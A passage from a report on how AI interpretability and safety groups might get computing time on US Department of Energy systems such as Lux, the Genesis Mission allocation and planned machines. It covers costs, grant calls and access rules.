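Even if the code ran at 2 per cent of peak, the minimum would cover more than 1,000 one-layer studies. OLCF doesn't advertise a price, but at $2 to $5 per GPU-hour, the assumed rental price for an NVIDIA H100, the minimum would cost $2.8 million to $7 million.

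OLCF says that no other system offers large-scale GPU access without a long-term reservation. That may matter to a company that wants 3,200 GPUs for 18 days. But an interpretability group usually needs eight to 80 GPUs for a night, and commercial providers rent out that many. Only a well-funded consortium with several years of planned work would have reason to consider buying time on Lux.

AMD may offer cheaper access to Lux. OLCF says the company will make some of its reserved time available to new partners. In July 2026, AMD invited researchers with funded projects to send it their models and computing problems so that it could identify work that was ready for Lux. It wants successful examples to show others, and a tested, public program for collecting activations on AMD GPUs would be a useful one. A group might ask for 300 node-hours, worth roughly $5,000 to $12,000 at those rental prices.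 However, AMD hasn't promised free time, and because it controls the hours, it can choose projects for their commercial value.

#### The Genesis half

The Genesis Mission's share is 1.75 million node-hours a year. At BF16 precision, that is equivalent to about 23 million Frontier node-hours, more than half of what INCITE awarded on Frontier for 2026. AMD names three kinds of project with time on Lux: designing fusion power plants, building models for materials and manufacturing, and predicting river flow and temperature in the Tennessee Valley.

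A safety group would normally have to join a Genesis project to use these hours, and competition is strong. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* quotes Darío Gil, the mission's director, as saying that the mission received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects. If each project came from one proposal, about 6 per cent succeeded, compared with 52 per cent in INCITE's latest round.

The easiest way to join is probably to help a team that already has an award. Suppose a materials team uses an open-weight model to suggest new alloys. An interpretability group could check whether the model represents the properties that make an alloy strong or mostly repeats examples from its training data. The group would get time on Lux and a real scientific problem to study, but the materials team would decide how much time to spend on wider questions, such as whether the model recognises safety tests.

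### What DOE's calls say about AI safety

DOE's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, a set of slides from March 2026, lists 21 topics for the $293 million call. None of the topic titles mentions interpretability, alignment or AI safety. Most of the topics apply AI to a field such as fusion, biotechnology or the electricity grid.

Two topics come closer to covering interpretability. "AI for Scientific Reasoning" could include a study of whether a model's written explanation matches the computation that produced its answer. "Cybersecurity for AI-driven Science Workflows" could include a search for hidden triggers in downloaded models. A proposal under either topic would still have to serve the programme's scientific goals.

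Phase I grants are worth $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and a team must measure whether AI improves its research enough to justify a bigger project. Phase II grants are worth $6 million to $15 million over three years. A Phase I grant would easily pay for a one-layer study. But proposals essentially need a binding commitment from an industry partner, according to Lockwood, which is a lot to ask for a short pilot. Goodfire would be an obvious partner for an interpretability team.

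The main deadlines for new teams passed in April and May 2026. A further deadline on 17 December is for Phase I winners seeking a Phase II award. DOE allows late applications but may reject them without review, so new teams are better off planning for the next call.

Safety is more explicit in the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which builds shared AI tools for the Genesis Mission. Its teams include "Model Evaluation" and "Safety and Security". ALCF's *Genesis Mission* says ModCon will provide "rigorous evaluation and safety tools" and support "trustworthy" AI workflows. Neither source mentions interpretability. The evaluation team might only score a model's answers to physics questions, and the safety team might concentrate on preventing an AI agent from damaging laboratory equipment or leaking data.

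Even so, ModCon is a better first contact than a team working on fusion or materials. An interpretability group could, for example, offer to train a dictionary for a model that Genesis scientists use and test whether it reveals failures that ordinary evaluations miss. ModCon's developers could then reuse the dictionary for other projects.

The funded projects may also include relevant work under less obvious titles. For example, a project on scientific agents could have an interpretability component. But the call's topics and the projects that officials highlight don't suggest that DOE has made interpretability a priority.

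### Machines that DOE has announced

Lux is the only one of these new systems known to be open to scientific users.

| System | Site | Hardware | Status | Likely access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | over 4,000 AMD MI355X GPUs | open since November 2026 | half Genesis, half paid |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | in development | Genesis research; no detailed rules |
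| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | planned | Genesis research and possibly reserved capacity |
| Doudna | NERSC | NVIDIA Vera Rubin chips | early-access system due first | probably similar to Perlmutter |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X GPUs | delivery due 2028 | probably similar to Frontier |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin chips | announced | nuclear security and laboratory research |

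Equinox was due in 2026, but sources disagree about its progress. gentic.news reported that workers were setting it up in May. In June, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described Equinox and Solstice as in the planning stages, and in July ALCF described them as in early development. Argonne is the better source because it is the host. If Equinox's GPUs have about 190 GB of memory each, eight could hold Kimi K2 Thinking at 8 bits but not in BF16. Because Equinox uses NVIDIA hardware, a group would also avoid most of the porting work that Aurora would require.

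Solstice is further off. Lockwood notes that its funding and location are unclear. In July 2026, Argonne asked companies and universities for ideas about a 100,000-GPU centre with NVIDIA as the main technology partner. Smith (2026) reports in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that the first phase needs at least $6 billion in private finance over 18 months. The request doesn't name Solstice, but the site, size and supplier match, so Argonne probably hopes to build Solstice this way.

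Argonne also asked how customers might reserve capacity at the centre, and how a consortium of universities and medical centres could give researchers access. One per cent of the centre's GPUs would be 1,000, enough to run more than 100 copies of Kimi. But private investors will expect a return on $6 billion, and Argonne hasn't said how many hours it would keep for researchers who can't pay.

Discovery looks more promising for independent groups, though it won't help them soon. DOE is buying this successor to Frontier in the traditional way, so it will probably allocate much of the machine's time through programmes such as INCITE and ALCC. Converge Digest gives 2029 as the start of user operations, a year after delivery. Announced dates can slip. The same article gave early 2026 for Lux, but scientists had to wait until November.

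Doudna will replace Perlmutter at NERSC. DOE's timeline includes a smaller early-access system, Cech, where researchers can prepare their software. NERSC's current AI for Science awards are for Perlmutter, so a group shouldn't count on Doudna for a study that starts this winter.

Mission and Vision belong to the nuclear security side of DOE. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025) says they will help scientists assess and modernize US nuclear security without nuclear tests. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* reports that both will use HPE's Cray GX5000 design. An outside safety group would probably need a Los Alamos collaborator to use even the unclassified parts of this programme.

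### Could the American Science Cloud host open-weight models?

The American Science Cloud is a set of software and services meant to connect DOE's computers, data and experiments. A scientist would ideally log in once, find a dataset, choose a model and send the work to a suitable machine without learning each laboratory's system. The project's first infrastructure partners include Oak Ridge, Argonne and NERSC. DOE gave it $40 million in December 2025, according to Lockwood.

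DOE's design includes a model catalogue, fine-tuning, large-scale inference and shared storage, which are most of the parts a public interpretability service needs. The cloud could keep approved copies of the largest open-weight models, so that research groups wouldn't each have to download two terabytes of weights and seek security approval for them. The same catalogue could also include trained dictionaries.

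The missing part is access to activations. Argonne is developing the cloud's inference services, and Argonne's existing service returns only text. To support interpretability, DOE would have to add software for remote experiments, such as the National Deep Inference Fabric's. Users could request a few activation vectors directly, but the software would have to write large sets of activations straight to Orion or another shared file system.

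One Lux node running Kimi all year would use only half a per cent of the Genesis Mission's share. With two nodes, one could handle interactive steering and the other overnight harvests. Staff time would probably cost more than the computing, because someone has to maintain the hooks, stop users from interfering with one another and update the software whenever a new model arrives.

DOE could justify this as part of its own mission. If its scientists rely on an open-weight model to plan experiments, ModCon's safety team has a good reason to inspect the model's internal computation, and outside researchers could help. The plan would depend on who gets access to the cloud. In March 2026, DOE experts were still working out its cybersecurity and user vetting, and limiting access to Genesis projects would exclude most independent safety groups.

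### Public computing with private and scientific priorities

DOE is arguably building the public AI infrastructure that safety researchers need. Lux can hold models that few universities can run, and it supports long-running services as well as batch jobs. The Genesis Mission Consortium, a partnership of laboratories, companies and universities, had 142 university members in July 2026, according to Burt. Microsoft has promised Genesis researchers $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years, and these credits could suit small interpretability studies better than a large supercomputer award.

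The opposing argument is that independent researchers are getting less say in how DOE's newest machines are used. A group that wants to study deception in a language model can ask for discretionary time on Frontier and explain why its question matters. To use Lux, it has to interest a Genesis team, persuade AMD or find millions of dollars. A Genesis team or AMD may agree, but each chooses projects for its own reasons, and neither has to support research that might show a popular model to be unsafe.

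The access rules now support the second view more strongly than the first. Lux has technical advantages, but a group without a Genesis partner should still apply for Frontier or Aurora, or rent GPUs. DOE could change this without buying another machine by setting aside 1 per cent of the Genesis share of Lux for small, independently reviewed projects. That would give researchers 17,500 node-hours a year, enough to keep two copies of Kimi loaded all year or to run several hundred one-layer studies.
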